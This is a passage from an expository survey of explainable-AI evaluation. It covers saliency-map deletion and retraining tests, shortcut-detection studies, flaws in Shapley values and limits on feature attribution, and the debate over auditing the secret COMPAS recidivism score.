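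*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight-randomisation test as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the objections to it. After the last three layers of a network were randomised, the heatmaps from the paper's own method, SplitLRP, had similarities to the originals of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on a third. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the similarity measure. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) runs the same test on five methods, along with a check that scrambles the image's pixels.

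### Why deleting pixels is an ambiguous test

The blurring experiment is a kind of deletion test. These tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's score or accuracy falls. A steep fall supposedly shows that the map found the pixels the network relies on.

However, a photograph full of grey holes is out of distribution for a network trained on intact photographs. The score may fall because the network lost important information or because it was not trained on images with holes. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of this mismatch. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information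 needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network could not use it.

One simulation had 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. Removing the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones, quickly lowered accuracy when the model wasn't retrained, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. The infidelity score has a similar weakness, since it also depends on how the model's output changes when inputs are altered.

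Deletion tests remain common, often alongside insertion tests, which start from an empty image and add the highest-ranked pixels first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs both tests with two kinds of replacement because the results depend on the settings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) investigates why the choice of replacement value can change which method ranks first, and calls both tests unreliable in their current state.

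*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that a heatmap can score highly without being a true explanation. It describes an optimiser that builds maps to score as well as possible on the insertion test. When applied to an all-black image, the optimiser could make six networks output a chosen label in 93% to 100% of trials. The image contained no object, so the optimiser was creating the evidence for the label. A constrained version reduced the rate to 0.1% or less.

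### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to remove the ambiguity. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks on the altered images. Because these networks are trained on images with replaced pixels, a fall in their accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. The researchers compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs at five levels of removal, training five networks for each combination.

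They included two rankings that ignore the model, a random one and an edge detector. The accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels, where lower is better for the explanation, were as follows:

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
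| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The three basic methods did worse than random at finding the pixels that a network needs. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which had lowered the infidelity score in every comparison that Yeh and colleagues tabulated, did worse still. On Birdsnap, networks retrained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 65.0% accuracy, close to their accuracy on intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of the noisy copies, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, both did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they observed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels.

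ROAR tests a different model from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They concede that when accuracy does not fall, the reason may be that other pixels carry the same information.

ROAR cannot tell a correct explanation from a wrong one for the lender whose model used only income. The correct explanation ranks income first. If income is removed, the retrained model will use postcode, which matches income perfectly in the data, so its accuracy will not fall. An explanation that wrongly ranks postcode first gets the same result. ROAR measures how much information remains in the data, which reflects the original model only indirectly.

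A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the holes. If a map picks out a bird precisely, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. A variant called ROAD fills the holes with estimates from the surrounding pixels, so their shape reveals less, and it also makes retraining unnecessary.

Blurring a heatmap can improve its result on both ROAR and ROAD, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished maps without using the model or the image. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested that smoothing might have this effect, after smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with those of two rival methods.

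Removing solid patches destroys more of an image than removing scattered dots, which is why Yeh and colleagues removed squares. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in another dataset, either as random pixels or as one random rectangle. Neither removal used a model, yet retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with the pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing. Across the methods they tested, the smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore owe some of their lead to deleting solid regions rather than to describing the network better. Song and colleagues advise reporting map smoothness with any ROAR score, and they note that their evidence comes from images, where neighbouring features are unusually redundant.

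Current work tries to avoid leaving holes in the input. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content being tested, so that the original model still receives a realistic scene. As a control, it deletes the same amount of content at random.

### A planted hospital tag

All of these tests measure whether a map identifies the right pixels. In practice, people often use saliency maps to find out whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as a label printed on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts to see whether explanations would expose them. In a dataset of hand X-rays for estimating a child's age, they added a hospital tag to every image from the youngest group. In other versions they used a striped pattern or a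 blurred background, and they repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They confirmed that each network had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to images without one. A network counted as reliant if the tag switched its answer to the tagged class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

When the tag was in the picture, maps of the networks that relied on the tag did highlight it, but maps of the normal networks often did too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For hand X-rays, gradient maps scored 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. For dogs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps of the network that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal. Maps of the normal networks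 may highlight the tag partly because a printed tag consists largely of sharp edges.

None of the methods worked reliably for a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose such pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were these:

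| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led the typical participant to reject the reliant model, and only after a warning. The maps lowered the reliant model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4, but a neutral rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation can reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective.

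### Students, doctors and a warning about faithfulness

If people can't detect an unfaithful explanation by looking at it, they could be told how faithful it is. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Each participant saw images with a highlighted region as the explanation and a number between 0 and 1 rating its faithfulness, then said whether they would recommend the model. The number was either very high or very low, and the highlighted region either made sense to an expert or did not. The models were imaginary, and the researchers drew the highlights by hand.

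On chest X-rays, the doctors tended to trust models whose highlighted regions matched their medical knowledge, whatever the faithfulness score. The students, who could not judge the regions, tended to follow the score, although not all of the results for laypeople were statistically significant. Expertise seems to have caused the difference, because the pattern reappeared with the students as the experts when Han and colleagues taught them, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies.

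Both habits lead to mistakes. A doctor who ignores the score will approve a model because its explanation looks sensible, even though the explanation is false. A layperson who follows only the score will approve a model that relies on the wrong part of the lung, because an explanation that shows this accurately scores well. The samples were small, and the researchers reduced them further by keeping only experts who had classified all four images correctly and laypeople who had got all four wrong. Real users would also be worse off than these participants because they don't get a reliable faithfulness score with each explanation.

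## Attributions that credit features the model does not need

Researchers learned only one thing about each network from the planted tags, but they can know a small logical function completely by listing its output for every possible input. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva searched such functions for predictions whose Shapley values conflict with the function's logic. They calculated the values exactly, so estimation error cannot explain the conflicts they found.

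### A function of three inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

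One of their functions has three inputs, each 0 or 1:

$$f = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3)$$

The symbols mean "and", "or" and "not". If $x_1$ is 1, the output copies $x_2$, and if $x_1$ is 0, it copies $x_3$. At the input $(1,0,1)$ the output is 0, because $x_1 = 1$ selects $x_2$, which is 0. The set $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. At $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The second set is sufficient because when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, the output is 1 whichever one the function copies. All three features are therefore relevant.

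The Shapley values depend on the average output when some features keep their values and the rest are equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Features that keep their values | Average output, input $(1,0,1)$ | Average output, input $(1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_3$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 |
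| All | 0 | 1 |

There are six orders in which the features can arrive. At $(1,0,1)$, $x_3$ comes first in two of them and raises the average from 1/2 to 3/4. In one order it follows $x_2$ alone and raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. In the other three it changes nothing. Its Shapley value is

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{2}{6}\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$$

so the irrelevant feature gets credit. At $(1,1,1)$, $x_1$ raises the average by 1/4 when it follows $x_2$ alone, lowers it by 1/4 when it follows $x_3$ alone, and otherwise has no effect. The two changes cancel, so the relevant feature $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of zero.

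Both errors can occur in a single prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $-1/2$ when $x_2 = 0$ and $3/2$ when $x_2 = 1$. At $(1,1)$ the first input alone determines the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 1/4. The paper also gives a continuous model with the same fault, so the fault does not depend on sudden jumps in the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that logical functions with both errors exist for every even number of inputs from four up.

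The conflicts also appear in models that were not built as counterexamples. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees, one that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and one that judges whether a fruit is ripe. For 19.7% of possible inputs to the first tree and 16.8% of those to the second, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value, in absolute terms, than a relevant one. For one patient, age and the absence of vomiting were enough to determine the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) was irrelevant but had a Shapley value of −0.14, compared with 0.04 for the absence of vomiting. The percentages give equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that real patients may never show.

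### Corrected Shapley values

The score of 1/8 for $x_3$ is calculated correctly. The Shapley value includes orders of arrival in which $x_1$ is still unknown when $x_3$ arrives. In those orders, learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises the expected output, because the function might copy $x_3$. The score is also consistent with the rule that useless features get zero, because *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that rule only for a feature that does not change the output at any input. The score correctly describes the function's average behaviour, but it is a misleading answer to whether this prediction depended on $x_3$.

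Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. They reply that earlier advocates of Shapley values promised a score of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction", and that people will read the scores that way. This is a fair point about how people use the scores, but it means the fault lies as much in interpretation as in calculation.

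The same researchers, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), later proposed a repair in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. They trace the errors entirely to averaging the output over unknown features, so they replace that step and keep Shapley's rule for dividing the credit. In their version, a set of features has the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares this to measuring a voter's power by how often that voter's support turns a losing side into a winning one. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For the three-input function, the corrected scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at $(1,0,1)$, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at $(1,1,1)$.

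The corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show which features raised the output and which lowered it. They can also hide the size of an effect, as with $f = 10x_1 + 0.1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where each input is 0 or 1. If any change in the output counts, only the two features together are sufficient, and each scores 1/2. If changes of up to 0.2 don't count, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

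Checking sufficiency also takes a lot of computation for a complex model, so Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, checks it on a sample of inputs, which may be the training data. On the lender's data, where income and postcode always match, each looks sufficient, so postcode would get half the credit in a model that uses only income. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets and report "essentially no correlation". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, so their claim is too strong for the simplest datasets. The comparison also doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

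### A question that complete and linear attributions cannot answer

Someone might use an attribution to learn which features are relevant, but a rejected borrower might also want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer that second question.

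The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

An example with income as the only feature shows why these properties are a problem. The baseline is an applicant who earns 20,000 and scores 0.2, and the borrower earns 50,000 and scores 0.6. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, whatever the model does between or beyond those two incomes. In one model, the score rises steadily with income. In another, it rises to 0.7 at 45,000 and then falls by 0.02 for every further thousand, reaching 0.6 at 50,000. If the borrower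 earned 52,000, the score would rise to about 0.63 in the first model and fall to 0.56 in the second. The attribution is 0.4 in both cases, so the borrower cannot use it to tell which model the lender has.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours one might want to tell apart. They treat the question as a statistical test. A test's specificity is the rate at which it correctly accepts one hypothesis (the score rises with income, say), and its sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly accepts the alternative. For any test that sees only the attribution,

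$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the model gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so no such test can beat it.

The proof makes three assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around the input, and the second is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the question is about. The third is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as networks of ReLU units can. If the borrower knew that the lender's model was linear, the third assumption would fail and the attribution would reveal the direction of the effect.

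The rates in the theorem are worst cases over all models in the class, so attributions might still do better on the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the attributions to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, perhaps because these methods describe the model near the input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

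These results are consistent with the earlier experiment on loan defaults, in which interventional SHAP did well. That experiment moved features to their averages, which is close to what SHAP measures, while the borrower is asking about a small change from the current value. Some published work confuses these two kinds of change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

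The theorem does not apply to direct testing, because direct testing observes how the model responds to the change in question. One can test whether a model is sensitive to a feature by trying random values in the range of interest and seeing whether the output changes. This never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a response confined to a very narrow range. Limiting how fast the output can change rules out such narrow responses. Suppose the output can change by no more than the feature does, the range is 0.05 wide, and only an output change of at least 0.01 matters. Any model with such a change must then respond across at least a fifth of the range, so eleven random trials will detect it more than 90% of the time. The number of trials needed grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for similar reliability.

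*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which has been verified with the proof checker Lean, relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently. If the lender retrained its model and the new one happened to use postcode instead of income, a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the two models.

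### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspect that explanation methods sometimes work backwards from the output, crediting whatever correlates with it instead of what produced it, which they call explanatory inversion. To test for it, they trained models normally and then, only at test time, made an uninformative part of the input correlate with the correct answer or the model's output. In numerical data with two informative inputs and four of pure noise, they made one noise input follow the target. In images of circles and squares, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every square. In sentences that a model classified by whether they contained "apple" or "banana", they inserted "peach" into most of the positive examples.

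An inversion score from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, measures the effect. It combines measures of an explanation's faithfulness and its reliance on the output. For a neural network on the numerical data, the change raised SHAP's score from 25.7 to 42.3 and LIME's from 26.8 to 43.6. The attributions also matched the two informative inputs less closely.

Tan and colleagues' repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, makes small changes to each feature, recalculates the attributions and shrinks those that fluctuate. They report an average improvement of 1.8%, which is the reduction, in percentage points, in how much the score rises when the misleading feature is present. With the repair, that rise grew in four of the 15 combinations of model and explanation method, but the score itself fell in all 15, often by more than 1.8 points. For SHAP on the neural network with the misleading feature, the score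 fell from 42.3 to 32.6.

A fall in this score is hard to interpret because the paper defines the reliance term inconsistently. The term is a correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output. In one passage, a high value indicates less inversion, but in the formula for the inversion score it indicates more. For $f = 3x$ with a baseline of 0, the correct attribution is $3x$, which moves exactly with the output, so the formula would penalise a perfect explanation. The proofs redefine the term as one minus the correlation, which would solve that problem. But the proof that the repair lowers reliance relies on the claim that the repair lowers the correlation, which would raise reliance under the new definition.

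There is also reason to doubt that the models ignored the misleading feature. The altered numerical input was present during training, and a flexible model can learn to depend somewhat on noise. TinyBERT, the language model behind the sentence classifier, had already been trained on general text and may well treat "peach" much like "apple". Tan and colleagues don't report checking whether the added features changed the outputs.

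Their own results suggest that the model responded to the altered numerical input, in which case crediting it was faithful. The input's attribution rose under all four methods they tried, including occlusion and integrated gradients. Both of these must give zero to an input that the model ignores, occlusion because removing the input changes nothing and integrated gradients because its gradient is zero everywhere. In their study of hospital tags, Adebayo and colleagues avoided uncertainty about whether the model used the input by first measuring how often the tag changed each network's answer.

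### Features that are unrelated to the label but used by the model

A feature can also be essential to a model even though it is useless for predicting the label by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Age is then a suppressor variable, which has no statistical relationship with the label but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another input.

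In the simplest case, the suppressor $X_2$ is independent of the label $Y$, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The model $x_1 + x_2$ recovers the label perfectly. Suppose separate coin tosses set $Y$ and $X_2$ to 1 or −1, and both come up 1. Then $X_1$ is 0 and the model's score is 1. Interventional SHAP gives all of the credit to $X_2$ and none to $X_1$. This is right as a description of the model, since $X_1$ is already at its average of 0, and resetting $X_2$ to its average of 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Conditional SHAP gives each input one half, so even the version that Chen and colleagues call "true to the data" credits the suppressor.

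Haufe and colleagues regard crediting a suppressor as a failure. They argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and they list LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods that break this rule. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, also marked methods down for failing to reject suppressors. But this standard tests explanations against the data rather than the model. In the mortality example, crediting BMI was unfaithful because the model did not use it, even though BMI was related to the label. Leaving out the suppressor would also be unfaithful, since the model uses it despite its being unrelated to the label.

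Haufe and colleagues also write that intervening on $X_2$ would not affect this model's output. That is true if $X_2$ itself changes in the world. If it fell to −1 while $Y$ stayed at 1, $X_1$ would rise to 2 and the sum would still be 1. But changing only the number entered for $X_2$ does affect the output, which becomes $0 + (-1) = -1$.

They are right that a faithful attribution may not help someone who wants to learn about the world. A high score for age would mislead a scientist looking for causes of the disease. A method called Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each input separately, avoids this mistake by giving $X_2$ no credit. But it therefore leaves out half of the formula $x_1 + x_2$. Replacing the opaque model with a readable one would not remove the problem either, since people can easily misread a linear model's weights in the same way.

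The distinction matters when the feature is a protected characteristic such as sex. A hiring model might give weight to sex because sex predicts job performance in the training data, or because the model uses it to correct another input for an irrelevant difference between men and women. A faithful attribution would report the weight in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would also need to know how sex relates to the other inputs and to job performance.

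## The COMPAS recidivism score: explaining a secret model

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American criminal courts have consulted the score when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, now trading as equivant, keeps the formula secret, so auditors have to work out what a link between the score and a protected characteristic means without seeing the model. COMPAS is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) tests it in a New Mexico jail.

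### What ProPublica measured

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) tested whether the score was accurate and whether it was biased, but did not try to reconstruct the formula. Its best-known result compares the score's errors by race. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

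ProPublica also asked whether other differences between the groups could account for the higher scores. It fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict the odds of a medium or high score from a weighted sum of features. The features were race, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge, whether the person later reoffended, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45).

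The regression's coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a black man who was otherwise the same, it gives 25.9%. This is the basis of ProPublica's statement that black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score. The relative gap shrinks as the baseline chance rises. If both men had five prior offences, the chances would be 45% and 57%, making the black man only 26% more likely to get a higher score.

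The company, equivant, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the comparison of errors ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, that the score is equally accurate for both groups, and that the regression was misspecified. ProPublica's own figures give some support to the claim of equal accuracy, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. Much of this dispute is about what fairness requires, which either side can argue without knowing the formula.

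A separate question is whether the regression's coefficient for race describes how COMPAS works. Rudin argues that ProPublica treated it as if it did, and uses the case as an example of mistaking an explanation for the model's logic. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A second model could therefore predict the scores well using a rule about race even if COMPAS had no such rule.

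### How a missing curve becomes an effect of race

Suppose a secret score depends only on age, and falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Two groups have different mixes of ages:

| Age | Secret score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 60 | 20 |
| 35 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 4 | 20 | 60 |

Two people of the same age always get the same score, but the average score is 6.6 in group A and 5.0 in group B. An analyst who records age only as "25 to 45" treats all 200 people as the same age, so a regression on age band and group gives group A a coefficient of 1.6 points. If the analyst allows a separate effect for each exact age, the coefficient falls to zero.

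Fitting a straight line to age can cause the same error. Suppose that half of group A is 25 and half is 45, while everyone in group B is 35. The average age is 35 in both groups, so a straight line predicts the same average score for each. The actual average scores are 6 for group A and 5 for group B, and the fit wrongly attributes the difference of 1 to belonging to group A.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica's regression went wrong in this way. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the raw score, before it is converted to the ten-point scale, as a weighted sum in which age has a negative weight. To isolate the effect of age, Rudin, Wang and Coker looked at the lowest raw score at each age. They assumed that the people with these scores had no criminal history and the least risky answers to everything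 else, so their scores differed only because of age.

Those lowest scores follow a curve, not the straight line they would form if the guide's equation were exact. The score for general reoffending falls by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, 0.033 until about 50, and 0.021 after that. By this estimate, age alone lowers the raw score by almost 0.9 points between 25 and 45, but ProPublica treated everyone in that range as the same age.

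Northpointe replied that the guide's equation was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this as a sign that the score may indeed depend nonlinearly on age. They also credit ProPublica for publishing its data and code, which they needed to find the problem.

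### How much of the racial gap remains

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the scores, then tried to predict the remainder with and without race as a feature. The typical error of their most accurate method was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once one accounts for age and criminal history.

But such a small change in error can hide a noticeable gap between groups. If two groups of equal size differ by $\delta$ on average, leaving out group membership adds $\delta^2/4$ to the mean squared error. The difference between 0.506 and 0.521 would then correspond to a gap of about 0.25 points, as much as the age curve changes over four or five years of young adulthood.

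The reconstruction also lacks some of the score's inputs, because the public data omit the answers to 12 questions about work and education and 10 about substance use. Rudin and colleagues therefore could not check that the lowest scorers had given the least risky answers to these questions. They acknowledge that only the maker can verify their hypotheses. They also point out that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses it. By the same reasoning, COMPAS could still use race even if a model without it is accurate.

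The missing answers could produce a racial gap even though the published equation does not include race. One question asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. If black defendants report more difficulty and the score counts the answer, they will get higher scores on average. Even then, "the score is high because he is black" would be a false description of the formula. Age can have a similar effect. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

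Even the number of inputs is disputed. Critics often say that COMPAS uses 137 variables, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) says that the risk score uses six inputs and that most of the 137 variables assess a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 variables behind the score for violent reoffending. The counts of six and 26 are compatible if some of the six inputs combine several answers.

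### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used distillation to study COMPAS and three other risk scores. They had past scores, outcomes and some of the features, but could not submit new cases. They trained a readable student to predict the score, and a second model of the same kind to predict who actually reoffended. Both models have the form

$$g(y) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

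Here $y$ is the prediction, and $g$ leaves a score unchanged but converts a probability to log-odds. Each $h_i$ is a curve for one feature, and each $h_{ij}$ is the joint effect of two features. Because each model is a sum of these terms, one can subtract the second model's curve for a feature from the student's, once the scores and outcomes are on comparable scales. The difference shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify.

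Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores with known inputs. The first, a formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. Given 40 features, the student model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with zero for the rest. For the second, a Chicago police score, the student gave weight to the eight features that the police said they used and none to eight others, including race and sex, although the unused features were informative in the model of outcomes. A student can therefore identify the right features when the data include all the inputs.

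On COMPAS, the student and the model of outcomes agreed on how risk varied with the number of prior offences, and with age between 20 and 70. The student assigned more risk to black defendants and to women than the outcomes justified, and less to white defendants and to men. Since the student could fit a nonlinear effect of age, missed nonlinearity in age is unlikely to explain the racial difference, but missing inputs still could. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination against black people.

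They also devised a test for missing inputs. If a score relies on something absent from the data that also helps predict reoffending, the student and the model of outcomes should both make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the sizes of their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The student was typically wrong by about 2 points on the ten-point scale, and a more flexible model did no better. Training on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so too little data was probably not the main problem.

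The test cannot detect an input that changes people's scores without helping to predict reoffending, because leaving it out would make only the student less accurate. An auditor would particularly want to find such an input.

The student also contradicts the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues: it assigns low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, whereas the reconstructed age curve is highest for the youngest people. Rudin and colleagues argue that such a student may use age as a stand-in for questionnaire answers missing from its data. Tan and colleagues note that only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and suggest that COMPAS may handle combinations of age and other features poorly. With access to the software, an examiner could test the effect of age by submitting questionnaires that differ only in age.

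### Can a partial explanation be true?

Rudin argues that every explanation of an opaque model is wrong somewhere. She concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model, because they cannot tell where the explanation is wrong.

Users can sometimes tell that a student is wrong about a defendant, for example when it predicts a score of 4 and COMPAS gives 8. But a student may also match the score for the wrong reason, as with the postcode imitation. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for reasons than for outputs, and she calls the use of different features the more important problem.

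The argument also assumes that the model is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, which may not be true of COMPAS. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. In that case, a complete and correct explanation would be short, and outsiders explain the model incorrectly because the formula is secret.

The argument also doesn't apply to narrow statements. "With all other answers the same, an older defendant never gets a higher score" is either true or false of COMPAS, whatever else the formula contains. Rudin partly accepts this when she proposes calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. ProPublica's regression is more defensible as a summary than as an explanation. In its data, black defendants were more likely to get higher scores than white defendants in the same age band with similar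 other recorded features, but this doesn't establish why.

A partial explanation can be accurate but leave out something its reader needs to know. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, and suspects that many judges don't know this. They would not learn it from a correct list of the three factors that contributed most to a defendant's score. Rudin would replace such scores with interpretable models, like a three-rule model she reports is as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County.

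### Explanations between opponents

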